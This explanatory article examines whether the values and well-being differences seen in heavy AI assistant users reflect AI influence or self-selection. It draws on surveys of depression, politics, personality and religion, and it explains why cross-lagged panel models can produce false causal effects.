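# Reverse causation and self-selection into heavy AI assistant use

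## Why heavy users' values can differ without AI having changed them

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions, draft text and hold conversations. Researchers find that people who use them many times a day differ on average from people who never do, both in how they feel and in what they value. The assistants may have changed their users, but heavy users may also have been different before they started, or already changing when they did.

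*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 20,847 adults, conducted in April and May 2025. Respondents placed their AI use on a seven-step scale from never to multiple times a day. They also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of neighbourhood, people who used AI every day scored about 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it multiple times a day scored about 0.9 points higher. Perlis and colleagues write that the result is equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, depressive symptoms causing AI use, or neither causing the other.

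The same puzzle arises in research that measured values rather than depressive symptoms. *AI and values* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2024) reports on a survey of 1,025 German internet users in March 2023. ChatGPT users gave more weight than non-users to enjoyment, novelty and power, while non-users gave more weight to conformity. The two groups hardly differed on tradition and independence of mind. A difference in average values between people at different levels of AI use is a usage gradient. The German gradient compares only users with non-users, so it cannot show how heavy users (people whose use is high by some stated measure, such as daily use) compare with occasional ones.

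### What a value is

Values are lasting priorities. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory Kero and colleagues used, treats them as goals that people find desirable in nearly every situation, that differ in importance and that guide choices. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) distinguishes ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. It sets out a 21-item questionnaire for the European Social Survey, which covers representative samples across Europe every few years. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how much each person resembles them. One of the two portraits for stimulation begins "He looks for adventures and likes to take risks."

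Researchers score each value by averaging a person's answers to its two or three items, then correcting for that person's average across all 21. They make this correction because some people give high ratings to everything, and Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on how much a person cares about one value relative to the others. Without it, a group of heavy users who simply tended to give high ratings would appear to hold every value more strongly.

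Opinions are about particular things and shift with the news, which makes them a poor guide to a person's deep priorities. Schwartz gives the example of survey researchers who had long classed people as "materialist" or "post-materialist" by the national goals they put first. When another team replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. Which wording produced more materialists depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time.

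Moods and well-being also differ from values in that they describe how life is going, not what a person wants from it. Somebody can have a miserable fortnight, score high for depression on the PHQ-9, and still rank ambition and tradition as before. When students answered a version of Schwartz's values questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .62 to .88, depending on the value (1 would mean that the two sets of scores lined up perfectly). Value scores do vary between sittings, then, but they are fairly stable for such short scales. A finding about depression or loneliness therefore cannot stand in for one about values, even where the logic of cause and effect is the same.

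### Four explanations

**AI changes values.** A student asks an assistant every evening how to handle quarrels with her parents. It keeps nudging her to decide for herself, and after a year she cares more about independence and less about tradition than she would have without its advice. Experiments give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a chatbot with a duty-based moral outlook made participants more inclined to judge by duty, though this inclination is narrower than a ranking of life goals.

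In **stable selection**, lasting traits or circumstances lead some people to use AI more. For example, two colleagues do the same job, but one has enjoyed trying new things since childhood and the other sticks with what works. When their employer buys an AI assistant, the first colleague has it open all day. Their values differ as much now as they did ten years ago.

If a person's lasting values lead them to use AI heavily, the causation is reversed, because the supposed outcome (their values) drives the supposed cause (their AI use). Stable selection can also occur without any causal link between values and use. For example, age, schooling or occupation may raise a person's use of AI and separately be associated with certain values.

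Mobile phones offer a precedent. Schwartz describes an Italian survey taken when only a third of the sample owned and used one. The owners put more weight on stimulation, hedonism, self-direction and achievement, and less on tradition. He had predicted this pattern from what Italians said phones were for: fun, excitement, freedom of movement and getting work done. The German ChatGPT users also put more weight on stimulation and hedonism. The Italian data also come from a single survey, so they cannot prove that the values came first, but few people would suppose that owning a phone had made people value pleasure more.

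In **shifting-value selection**, people whose values are already changing start using AI, or use it more, because of that change or whatever caused it. For example, a man leaves the town and church he grew up in for a job in a city. Over the two years around the move, he comes to value tradition less and independence more. He also has nobody nearby to ask about leases and tax forms, so he asks an assistant, at first weekly and then daily. Anyone comparing his survey answers from before and after the move would see his values change as his use rose, and might think the assistant caused the change when the move did.

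A change in values may prompt AI use, as when someone who is losing patience with authority starts looking for advice that does not come from a boss or a priest. Such a change could plausibly begin without AI, since Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* that people's values changed more the more their lives had changed. People also pick up new tools when they start a new job, move or separate from a partner.

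Values and AI use affect each other over time. For example, an ambitious saleswoman might adopt an assistant to get ahead. It helps, her manager praises her, success comes to matter even more to her, and she gives the assistant more of her work. The closest documented parallel concerns a personality trait and military service, not values and AI use. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, cites research in which less agreeable people were more likely to choose military service and became even less agreeable after joining. This is selection followed by influence, but a full feedback loop would also require the drop in agreeableness to affect how long they served. Bardi and colleagues knew of no evidence of selection and influence together for values.

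### What each explanation predicts

All four accounts can produce the same usage gradient in a single survey. They differ on what happened before heavy use began and on what would happen if a researcher changed people's use at random.

| Explanation | Do future heavy users already differ before heavy use begins? | Is the difference already growing then? | Do values move when use changes at random? |
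|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes values | No | No | Yes |
| Stable selection | Yes | No | No |
| Shifting-value selection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feedback | Yes | Often | Yes |

Random assignment matters in the last column because it makes people's assigned AI use independent of their values. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, but its main outcome was loneliness, not values.

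The rows describe pure cases, but real data may reflect a mix. If stable selection and a one-way AI effect are both present, the answers are yes, no, yes, which is also a possible pattern under feedback. Distinguishing the two requires further evidence on whether people whose values changed later changed their use. A "yes" in the last column also doesn't show how large the effect is. AI might account for a tenth of a gradient and selection for the rest.

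Someone who goes from monthly to weekly to daily use has been exposed to AI well before becoming a heavy user by a daily-use measure. If light use already has some influence, an AI effect alone could produce a difference in values, and even a growing one, before heavy use begins. The safest baseline is therefore a measurement from before a person's first use. This gradual build-up is also why the table has "often" for feedback, because the loop may have been running for some time at low levels of use.

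### Why a smooth slope settles nothing

Suppose a survey finds that the more people use AI, the more strongly they hold some value. In a drug trial, larger effects at larger doses are persuasive evidence that the drug works because doctors set the doses. But AI users choose how much they use it. If people with more of some trait tend both to use AI more and to hold the value more strongly, the value will rise steadily with use even if AI has no effect on it.

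Age can make heavy users' values differ from other people's, because younger adults use chatbots more and also tend to care more about stimulation. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 21% of American adults under 30 used chatbots several times a day or more in February 2026, and another 11% used them about once a day. Among people 65 and over, the shares were 4% and 3%. In a representative Italian sample of 5,867 people, Schwartz reports a correlation of −.29 between age and how much people value stimulation.

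This example uses 100 people from each of Pew's two age groups and assumes that every young person scores 4 on stimulation and every old person scores 3, regardless of AI use. The 25 people who use chatbots several times a day (21 young, 4 old) average 3.84. The 14 who use them about once a day average 3.79, and the remaining 161 average 3.42. Average stimulation rises with use even though AI has not changed anyone's values.

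Comparing only people of the same age would remove this particular slope. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age and several other background traits, and the association between AI use and depressive symptoms remained. But adjustment can account only for what a survey has measured. A taste for novelty, living alone or a job full of paperwork can produce the same kind of slope, and Perlis and colleagues say they could not rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. An uneven slope doesn't settle the question either. In their data, the heaviest users scored slightly lower than once-a-day users, but the margins of error overlap so widely that the dip is not evidence for or against an effect of AI.

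### Comparing people, and comparing one person over time

Every gradient so far comes from between-person comparison, which compares different people with each other. Within-person comparison, which compares the same person at different times, can give a different result. For example, heavy users may care less about tradition than light users, even if nobody's attachment to tradition falls when their own use rises.

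Within-person comparison requires a panel study, in which researchers survey the same people repeatedly in rounds called waves. A survey that uses a new sample every few years can show how values change across a country, but it can't show whether a particular person's values have changed.

The study of life transitions by Bardi and colleagues includes a small panel that shows why it helps to survey people more than once. The researchers surveyed trainees at an English police force in the second week of training and again nine months later, and 39 people answered both times. At the first survey, the trainees already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than 912 Britons in the same age range, which roughly matches what the job demands. After nine months of training, including periods of operational duty, none of the ten values had changed significantly on average. If the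 researchers had surveyed the trainees only at the end, they would have found recruits with police officers' values and could easily have attributed those values to the training.

The case is good evidence for selection, but it isn't conclusive. Thirty-nine people are too few to reveal a small change, and the recruits had already sworn an oath and received their uniforms by the second week, so their values may have begun to change by then. The average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. Trainees' security scores at the start barely predicted their scores nine months later (a correlation of .12), so some must have come to care more about security and others less. Selection also doesn't always explain the whole difference. Among Poles who migrated to Britain, whose daily lives changed far more, Bardi and colleagues found clearer signs that values changed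 after the transition.

Bardi and colleagues left a lag of nine months between measuring the supposed cause and its supposed effect, because earlier studies had found meaningful value change over gaps at least that long and a less clear pattern over three months. The German ChatGPT users answered in March 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than four months, so selection is the likelier source of most of the difference in values. This argument from timing is not conclusive, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) argues that change can happen much faster. Kero and colleagues would have needed answers from the same people before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to know whether the difference was already there.

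## Which existing traits predict heavy AI use

HealthDay's *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms* (2026) reports that, in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily AI use was more common among men, younger adults and people with more education. Most adults had finished their schooling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so their AI use cannot explain their level of education.

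### Politics, education and jobs

The fullest example is a working paper on party politics, *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). It uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, a recurring and representative survey of the US workforce, with 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65 between spring 2024 and the end of 2025. Workers read a definition of AI that included more than chatbots, then said how often they used it at work. Heavy use here means daily or a few times a week. The study measured party affiliation but not values.

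A larger share of Democrats than Republicans used AI heavily in every round. The shares were 13.2% and 9.6% in spring 2024, and 27.8% and 22.5% in the last quarter of 2025. Bloom and Makridis counted independents under the party they had last named and dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent. When they kept independents as a separate group, it fell between the two parties, with 26.3% using AI heavily at the end of 2025.

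Bloom and Makridis then pooled all the rounds and compared Democrats with Republicans who were alike in various respects.

| What the comparison holds constant, besides survey date | Democrats minus Republicans, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | +4.8 |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | +4.1 |
| Education | +0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Broad occupation | +1.6 |
| Industry | +2.3 |
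| All of these | −2.1 |

The published figures suggest that education accounts for roughly 4.0 points of the 4.8-point gap in heavy AI use between Democrats and Republicans. In this sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI heavily than people who had never been to college. Multiplying the 27-point difference in graduates by 16.2 points gives Democrats an advantage of about 4.4 points. More Republicans had some college education without a degree, which reduces that advantage by about 0.4 points.

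The safer reading of the table is that Democrats and Republicans with similar schooling and jobs use AI about equally. The last row shows Republicans as the heavier users once everything is held constant, but that result is fragile. It uses only 27,011 of the 34,749 responses, so it does not cover the same people as the first row. When Bloom and Makridis scored frequency of use from 0 to 10 instead, the fully adjusted difference was −0.10 and not distinguishable from zero. Holding occupation constant can also create a difference between the parties that party does not cause. Suppose people go into software either because they live in a big, Democratic-leaning city or because they love gadgets. Republicans in software would then be more likely than their Democratic colleagues to love gadgets, and would use AI more, even if party had no effect on AI use.

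Before any adjustment, people who use AI heavily at work are more Democratic than their colleagues, so a comparison of the two groups will show differences on whatever values divide the parties. Adjusting for education and jobs is a sensible way to avoid mistaking those differences for an effect of AI.

The same adjustment is much less helpful for finding out whether values drive use, because values may lead to AI use through education and occupation. A teenager who prizes independent thought may stay at university longer and then take a desk job where her employer provides an AI assistant. Adjusting for her degree and job removes that path, so an adjusted gap of zero does not mean that values played no part. Bloom and Makridis also did not compare workers' politics before and after they took up AI, although about 70% of respondents answered more than once and the panel could in principle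 support such a comparison.

### How age alone produces a gap, and a trend

Age can create a false trend over time, as well as a gap like the earlier one in stimulation. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives the share of American adults in each age group who have ever used ChatGPT. The example below uses this share as a proxy for heavy use, though a single use is enough to count. The last column gives invented figures for the share of each age group that endorses some traditional value. Each figure is fixed and is the same for users and non-users in that group.

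| Age | Ever used ChatGPT, 2023 | Ever used ChatGPT, 2026 | Endorse the value (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 40% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 50% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 70% |

With 100 people in each age group, the 2026 figures give 172 users and 228 non-users. About 87 of the users (50.8%) endorse the value, compared with about 133 of the non-users (58.2%). The gap is about 7.3 points, even though AI has had no effect on anyone in this example.

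A stricter measure of use, counting only daily users, gives a similar result. Pew Research Center (2026) reports daily chatbot use of 31%, 34%, 19% and 7%, from the youngest group to the oldest. At these rates, daily users average 50.2% and everyone else 56.4%. The 6.2-point gap is slightly smaller than under the broader measure, partly because the comparison group now includes many younger people who use chatbots occasionally.

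The 2023 column adds a further trap. In that year users would have averaged 48.3% and non-users 56.4%. By 2026 both figures have gone up, by 2.5 points for users and 1.7 for non-users, while the population as a whole has stayed at 55% throughout. What happened is that people in between changed sides. Those who took up ChatGPT after 2023 were older, and so more traditional, than the existing users, but younger and less traditional than the people who still held out. Their move raised both averages. A researcher with a fresh sample of users each year would see ChatGPT users growing more traditional and could easily credit the chatbot. (Pew changed its question in 2026, so the real growth in use is less certain than the table suggests, but the arithmetic does not depend on its exact size.)

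Adjusting for age would remove both the gap and the trend. Surveys seldom ask about personality, though, and there researchers have to go looking.

### What browsing records show about personality

Because people are poor judges of how much they use a technology, Emily McKinley and colleagues asked volunteers for up to 90 days of their Chrome browsing history and counted visits to AI websites. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports that AI sites made up 1% of visits by 499 students from two universities and 0.44% of visits by 455 members of the public. ChatGPT received more than 85% of the students' AI visits, and a small number of students accounted for most of the traffic.

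McKinley and colleagues also measured three aversive traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), narcissism and psychopathy. Students with higher narcissism and psychopathy scores visited AI sites slightly more. In the public sample, AI use was modestly linked to Machiavellianism instead. Students whose AI visits exceeded 4% of their browsing scored much higher than other students on all three traits, a pattern that was less clear among the public. No single aversive trait predicted overall use in both samples. A favourable attitude to AI did, though people may like AI because they use it.

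These records are better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, since people's own estimates of their AI use in the public sample matched their browsing only moderately well. But the records leave out phone apps and every browser except Chrome, so a student who talked to ChatGPT all day on her phone would have counted as a light user. A share of browsing also doesn't show how much someone uses AI. Two students might each open ChatGPT ten times a day, but if one visits 100 pages and the other 1,000, their shares are 10% and 1%.

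Another data set also links Machiavellianism to AI use. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed twelve studies of personality and tools built on large language models. In one of these studies, by de Winter and colleagues, Machiavellianism was the strongest predictor of ChatGPT use and was also associated with using it without telling anyone. The German survey by Kero and colleagues found that ChatGPT users put more weight on power, a value that plausibly appeals to manipulative people. These findings give some reason to think that wanting to get ahead leads people to use AI. But trait scores are only indirect evidence about values, because they measure how people tend to behave rather than what they want out of life.

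### Why findings on the Big Five conflict

Most personality research on AI users concerns the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and responsibility), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Findings on how these traits relate to amount of use are inconsistent.

One study in the review by Wittig and colleagues linked more ChatGPT use to higher openness, lower agreeableness and lower neuroticism, but found no link with conscientiousness. Two others linked conscientiousness to less use. In contrast, *Personality traits predict students’ use of generative AI in higher education* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which organised students, as well as curious and outgoing ones, were more likely to use AI for learning. De Winter and colleagues found that no Big Five trait clearly predicted ChatGPT use once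 they allowed for other differences between people.

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. In two of the reviewed studies, conscientious people rated AI as more useful and easier to use. But a conscientious student can find a chatbot very useful and still write her own essay, so studies of opinions and studies of frequency of use may reach opposite results and both be correct. Kero and colleagues found a similar split for values. Germans who valued tradition were less positive about AI, yet ChatGPT users and non-users barely differed in how much they valued it. Heavy use also differs from problematic use, since someone can work with an assistant all day without having a problem with it. PsyPost's *Narcissistic individuals are more prone to problematic use of generative AI* describes a survey of 677 active users that measured problematic use, not amount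 of use.

Which traits predict heavy use also depends on the sample. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (Xu, Hu and Mu, 2026) surveyed 661 fourth-year medical students at one Chinese university in late 2025. Nearly 72% used AI for learning at least several times a week, and only 1% never did. Openness had no clear link with how often these students used AI, and neither did conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness. Openness includes a taste for novelty, which may affect who tries a chatbot when few people use one, but can make little difference to who tries one in a class where almost everyone has.

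Neuroticism was the exception, with each extra point on the scale associated with 10% lower odds of being in a higher category of use. A four-point difference, or two standard deviations, corresponds to odds about a third lower. Perlis and colleagues, however, found higher depression scores among daily AI users, even though low mood is part of neuroticism. The results may differ because the two surveys captured different behaviour. Anxious students might avoid AI for coursework, while unhappy adults might turn to it for company or advice.

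Xu and colleagues also asked about nine uses of AI. More open students were more likely to use it to translate medical literature, and more conscientious students were more likely to use it to work through clinical cases. The second use comes from the paper's results section; the abstract gives it as learning about medical tests. Nine uses and five traits make 45 pairings, so we would expect about two to pass the usual test of significance by chance. Both of these associations passed it fairly comfortably, but they need to be repeated in another class before anyone relies on them.

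Wittig and colleagues surveyed software developers about their experiences with coding assistants, with 29 people in the first round and 11 in the second, a year later. More agreeable developers reported worse experiences at work in the first round and better ones in the second. With samples this small, the reversal may be due to chance.

### What people use AI for

Counts of messages or days don't distinguish a programmer's bug fixes from a widower's late-night conversations. Different people have reasons to use AI in each way, so the traits that predict heavy use depend on which kind of use makes up most of the count.

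Heavy AI use usually consists mostly of work and information seeking. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for work tasks, while one in ten adults used them for emotional support. *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) reports a similar imbalance among 222 young adults: 82.5% often used chatbots for practical needs and 6.8% for social and emotional ones. Overall frequency of use correlated .46 with practical use but only .13 with emotional use, so the heavy users in a group like this are mostly people with a lot of work to do. Practical and emotional use were almost unrelated (a correlation of .05).

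*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a very different group: 1,131 US adult users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, including friends and romantic partners. Participants reported the size of their circle of close contacts, the intensity of their chatbot use (a scale covering both frequency and emotional involvement) and their main reason for using it. The final outcome was well-being, not values.

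People with fewer close contacts did not use Character.AI more intensely. The standardised coefficient for number of close contacts was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.07), so any link in either direction is probably small. However, people with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it (−0.03, from −0.05 to −0.01), and they disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots (−0.10). A study that measured only intensity would have missed both associations.

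The link between companionship use and smaller social networks depends on how companionship is identified. Only 11.8% of users named it as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Zhang and colleagues also read chat histories from 237 users, 93% of whom had at least one companion-like conversation. The link to smaller networks was borderline when based on users' descriptions, and there was no clear link when based on chat histories. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main reason. Everyone in the sample already used Character.AI, so the survey cannot show who starts using it. Panel studies are needed to test whether loneliness predicts later use.

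Purpose and frequency can also be correlated. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed US adults and classed 66% of daily chatbot users as companion users, against 35% of those who used chatbots a few times a month. This seems inconsistent with the near-zero correlation among the 222 young adults, unless the centre defines companion use much more broadly. Until studies agree on such definitions, it is more practical to measure amount and purpose separately. Purposes differ by group even at work. Among the AI users in the Gallup panel, Democrats were more likely to use it to generate ideas, and Republicans to deal with customers.

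### Religion and values

Few studies have compared people's measured values with their AI use. *An Analysis of Students’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Glaveanu and Maier, 2025) asked 508 students in Bucharest about their personal values, but it measured their attitudes to ChatGPT, not how much they used it. *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI* (Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson, 2026) names personal values as an influence on whether professionals use AI for decisions, but it is exploratory and useful mainly as a reason to run a larger study. The German survey of March 2023 remains the most direct comparison of the ten Schwartz values, though it covers only early users.

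The best recent evidence concerns religion, which is similar to the value of tradition but not the same. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They asked how often people prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. More religious respondents sought such advice more often, with correlations of .31 and .33, and the link held after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics.

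Zheng and colleagues attribute the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice mainly to a general habit of seeking advice. Religious respondents also consulted 13 non-religious, non-AI sources more often. In the first study, almost no direct link remained after accounting for that habit, open-mindedness on moral issues and belief in AI's moral authority. In the second study, which accounted for slightly more explanations, a small direct link remained. This is selection on a stable trait, since people who take moral questions to others also take them to chatbots.

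Some of the correlation between praying, consulting other advisers and asking AI for advice may come from the response scale. All three questions used the same seven-point scale, from never to once a day or more, so respondents who lean towards the high end of any scale would score higher on all three. When people rated how religious they were on a different scale, the correlations with AI advice were weaker (.21 and .27), as one would expect if the shared scale had inflated the others. These weaker correlations were still clear, so the shared scale does not explain the whole link.

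This outcome covers only requests for moral advice, so it doesn't show whether religious people use AI more in total. It may still be the most important use for research on values, because asking a chatbot what is right gives it a more direct chance to influence the user than asking it to fix a spreadsheet. Selection into moral advice could also hide an effect of AI as easily as imitate one. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which exposure to robot preachers weakened religious commitment. If chatbots did the same, people who ask them for moral advice might start out 10 points more religious than everyone else and lose 3 points through the advice. A single survey would then find them 7 points more religious than other people, with no sign that AI had made them less so.

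## Cross-lagged models and lasting differences between people

Psychologists usually analyse panel studies with a cross-lagged panel model. It has two equations, one for AI use (U) and one for a value (V), such as how much a person prizes independence:

Uₜ = a₁ + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + c₁Vₜ₋₁ + e₁

Vₜ = a₂ + b₂Vₜ₋₁ + c₂Uₜ₋₁ + e₂

The subscript t marks the current wave and t−1 the wave before. The constants a₁ and a₂ set the general level of each score. The autoregressive coefficient b₁ measures how well earlier use predicts later use, and b₂ measures how well earlier values predict later values. The cross-lagged coefficient c₁ measures how well earlier values predict later use, and c₂ measures how well earlier use predicts later values. The terms e₁ and e₂ contain whatever the equations leave unexplained. Researchers let these two terms correlate because something like a new job can affect both use and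 values in the same year.

Suppose a survey measures use in days per week and independence on a six-point scale, and c₂ is estimated to be 0.05. If two people had the same independence score last year, but one used AI six days a week and the other used it two days a week, the model predicts that the heavier user will score 0.2 points higher this year.

Researchers read the cross-lagged coefficients as a test of direction because a cause has to come before its effect. If only c₂ differs from zero, use seems to change values. If only c₁ does, values seem to drive use, and if both do, each seems to affect the other. Usami, Todo and Murayama (2019), in *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research*, connect this reading with Granger causality, an idea from econometrics in which one variable counts as a cause of a second if its past improves a forecast based on the second variable's own past.

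The cross-lagged panel model improved on an older method, in which researchers compared the raw correlation between early use and later values with the one between early values and later use. Heavy users who already differ from other people at the first wave will probably still differ at the second, so those correlations can be large even when nobody has changed. The model includes each variable's own past, which was supposed to solve this problem. According to Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, criticism of the raw correlations helped make the model popular. Usami and colleagues reviewed 270 medical papers that had applied models of this family since 2009 and found that 257 had used the cross-lagged panel model.

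### How a lasting difference produces false effects

In a hypothetical population, AI use and a particular value have no effect on each other. Each person has a lasting level of both, and these levels correlate 0.5, perhaps because curious people tend to be high on both. Each survey score also includes a temporary fluctuation that is unrelated to anything else and gone by the next wave. If lasting levels account for 60% of the variance in each score, the use score (U) and the value score (V) each correlate 0.6 with themselves across two waves, and they correlate 0.3 with each other both within a wave and across waves.

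With all scores on a standard scale (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the coefficient for earlier use predicting later values depends on only three correlations:

c₂ = (U₁ with V₂ − V₁ with V₂ × U₁ with V₁) / (1 − (U₁ with V₁)²)

c₂ = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.12 / 0.91 = 0.13

The coefficient in the other direction is also 0.13, because the two variables have the same properties in this example. The model therefore estimates effects of use on values and of values on use, although neither exists. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (Cao, 2026) derives a more general form of this result and credits the formula to *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015).

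The error arises because a person's earlier score is a poor measure of their lasting level. Two people might both score exactly average on independence at the first wave, while one is an average AI user and the other is one standard deviation above average. Since lasting use and lasting independence are positively correlated, the heavier user's lasting independence is probably slightly above average too, with a best guess of 0.13 above. If so, this person's score at the first wave was temporarily low. By the second wave it has returned to its usual level, which looks like a rise in independence following heavy use.

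In a survey of 500 people, an estimate of 0.13 would be about three and a half standard errors from zero and would easily pass the usual significance test. A larger survey would make the false effect look more certain.

The model can also get the direction wrong. AI use probably fluctuates more than values do, so suppose that lasting levels account for 40% of the variation in use and 80% of the variation in the value, while U and V still correlate 0.3. The coefficient for values predicting use is now 0.20, and the one for use predicting values is 0.07. A researcher would conclude that values drive use three times as strongly as use drives values. But the whole imbalance comes from use being less stable, so anyone looking for reverse causation has reason to be wary of such a result.

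The cross-lagged panel model can also miss a real effect. In one of Cao's examples, restated here for AI, people with consistently high use tend to care less about tradition (a correlation of −0.5), but a temporary rise in a person's use leads them to care slightly more about it (an effect of 0.10). The model estimates the effect of use on tradition at −0.01, which is near zero and has the wrong sign. It also estimates an effect of tradition on use of −0.07, when there is none.

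### How common the false effects are

In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) simulated data under what he considered realistic assumptions. The cross-lagged panel model was very likely to produce spurious cross-lagged effects, and it sometimes underestimated real ones.

A follow-up paper, *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects*, tested the model on real data from a large longitudinal study by fitting it to pairs of variables picked at random from those correlated between .20 and .70. At least some evidence of a significant causal effect emerged in 98% of the pairs. Some of these variables may affect each other, but it is hard to believe that nearly all do. The study's size cannot fully explain this result either. A very large sample can make tiny effects significant, but the median effect among these pairs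 was larger than the median in the published literature. Models that allowed for lasting traits or passing states produced fewer significant effects.

A significant cross-lagged coefficient therefore adds very little information beyond the original correlation, although it does not follow that 98% of all cross-lagged findings are false. The risk of a false finding also depends on the size of that correlation. The links that Zheng and colleagues found between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice were about .3, as in the example above. If a usage gradient amounted to a correlation of only .1, with everything else unchanged, the false coefficient would be 0.04, which would usually be significant in a survey of 5,000 people but not in one of 500.

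### Separating lasting levels from ups and downs

Hamaker and colleagues proposed a remedy, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It starts by splitting each score into three parts:

Uₜ = average use at wave t + the person's lasting level of use + uₜ

Vₜ = average value score at wave t + the person's lasting level of the value + vₜ

Suppose respondents send an AI assistant 20 messages a week on average at the second wave, and one woman's lasting level is 10 above the average. If she sends 36, her score splits into 20 + 10 + 6. The 20 is the average for that wave, which includes changes that everybody shares, such as a general rise in AI use between 2025 and 2026. The 10 is her random intercept, and the remaining 6 (u₂) is how far she is from her usual level.

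The cross-lagged equations then apply only to these departures:

uₜ = b₁uₜ₋₁ + c₁vₜ₋₁ + e₁

vₜ = b₂vₜ₋₁ + c₂uₜ₋₁ + e₂

The equations look almost the same as before, but the coefficients have different meanings. A high b₁ now means that someone who is using AI more than usual for them at one wave tends still to be doing so at the next, rather than that heavy users stay heavy users. c₂ now measures whether someone who has been using AI more than usual goes on to score above their own usual level on the value. A positive c₁ means that people whose value score is unusually high for them go on to use AI more than they usually do. The stable part of the usage gradient appears separately, as a correlation between the lasting levels. In the population with no effects, this model would correctly give cross-lagged coefficients of zero and a correlation of 0.5 between lasting levels.

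Three waves are the minimum because two cannot distinguish a lasting level from one that fades slowly. In the example, V correlates 0.6 between the first and second waves. The cross-lagged panel model can reproduce this exactly, with some of each score carrying over to the next wave. But carry-over weakens with every step, so the same coefficients imply a correlation of only 0.38 between the first and third waves. The true correlation between those waves is still 0.6, because a lasting level doesn't weaken.

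The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of data. Two variables measured twice yield ten variances and covariances, and the cross-lagged panel model uses all ten. The random-intercept model has three more quantities to estimate: how much lasting levels of use vary, how much lasting levels of the value vary, and how far the two vary together. Three waves yield 21 variances and covariances, and the model needs 20 if its coefficients may differ from wave to wave. In the review by Usami and colleagues, 106 of the 270 medical papers had only two waves.

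Switching models often changes the results. Usami fitted both models to six waves of data on how much smoking 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota noticed in films and how much they smoked. This is a fair parallel to AI use because people partly choose their exposure in both cases. The cross-lagged effects differed between the two models in size, significance and even sign, and the random-intercept model fitted better.

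Usami and colleagues had earlier refitted models to five datasets from published medical studies. Adding random intercepts shrank the cross-lagged estimates to about two thirds of their former size on average and increased their standard errors by about 60%. The sample is small because they requested 50 datasets and obtained five, but one would expect smaller and less certain effects after removing lasting differences between people. A panel of AI users would need to be large enough to detect smaller effects despite larger standard errors.

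### Objections to the random-intercept model

Defenders of the older model say it suits the questions psychologists ask. Hamaker (2023) notes in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that they point to the many psychological theories about longer-lasting differences between people. The worry about AI is arguably of this kind. Most people care more about what years of heavy use would do to somebody's values than about whether a busy fortnight with a chatbot moves those values a little above their usual level for three months. The random-intercept model sets aside the lasting differences in which the effect of years of use would show up.

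This is a good reason to think that the random-intercept coefficient may answer the wrong question, but it doesn't justify using the older model, whose estimate of 0.13 is false whichever question a researcher has in mind. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend defining a precise causal question first, then choosing the study design and analysis to fit it. For AI, one such question is "what would happen to people's independence scores if they used an assistant daily for two years instead of weekly?" It isn't obvious that either model answers it.

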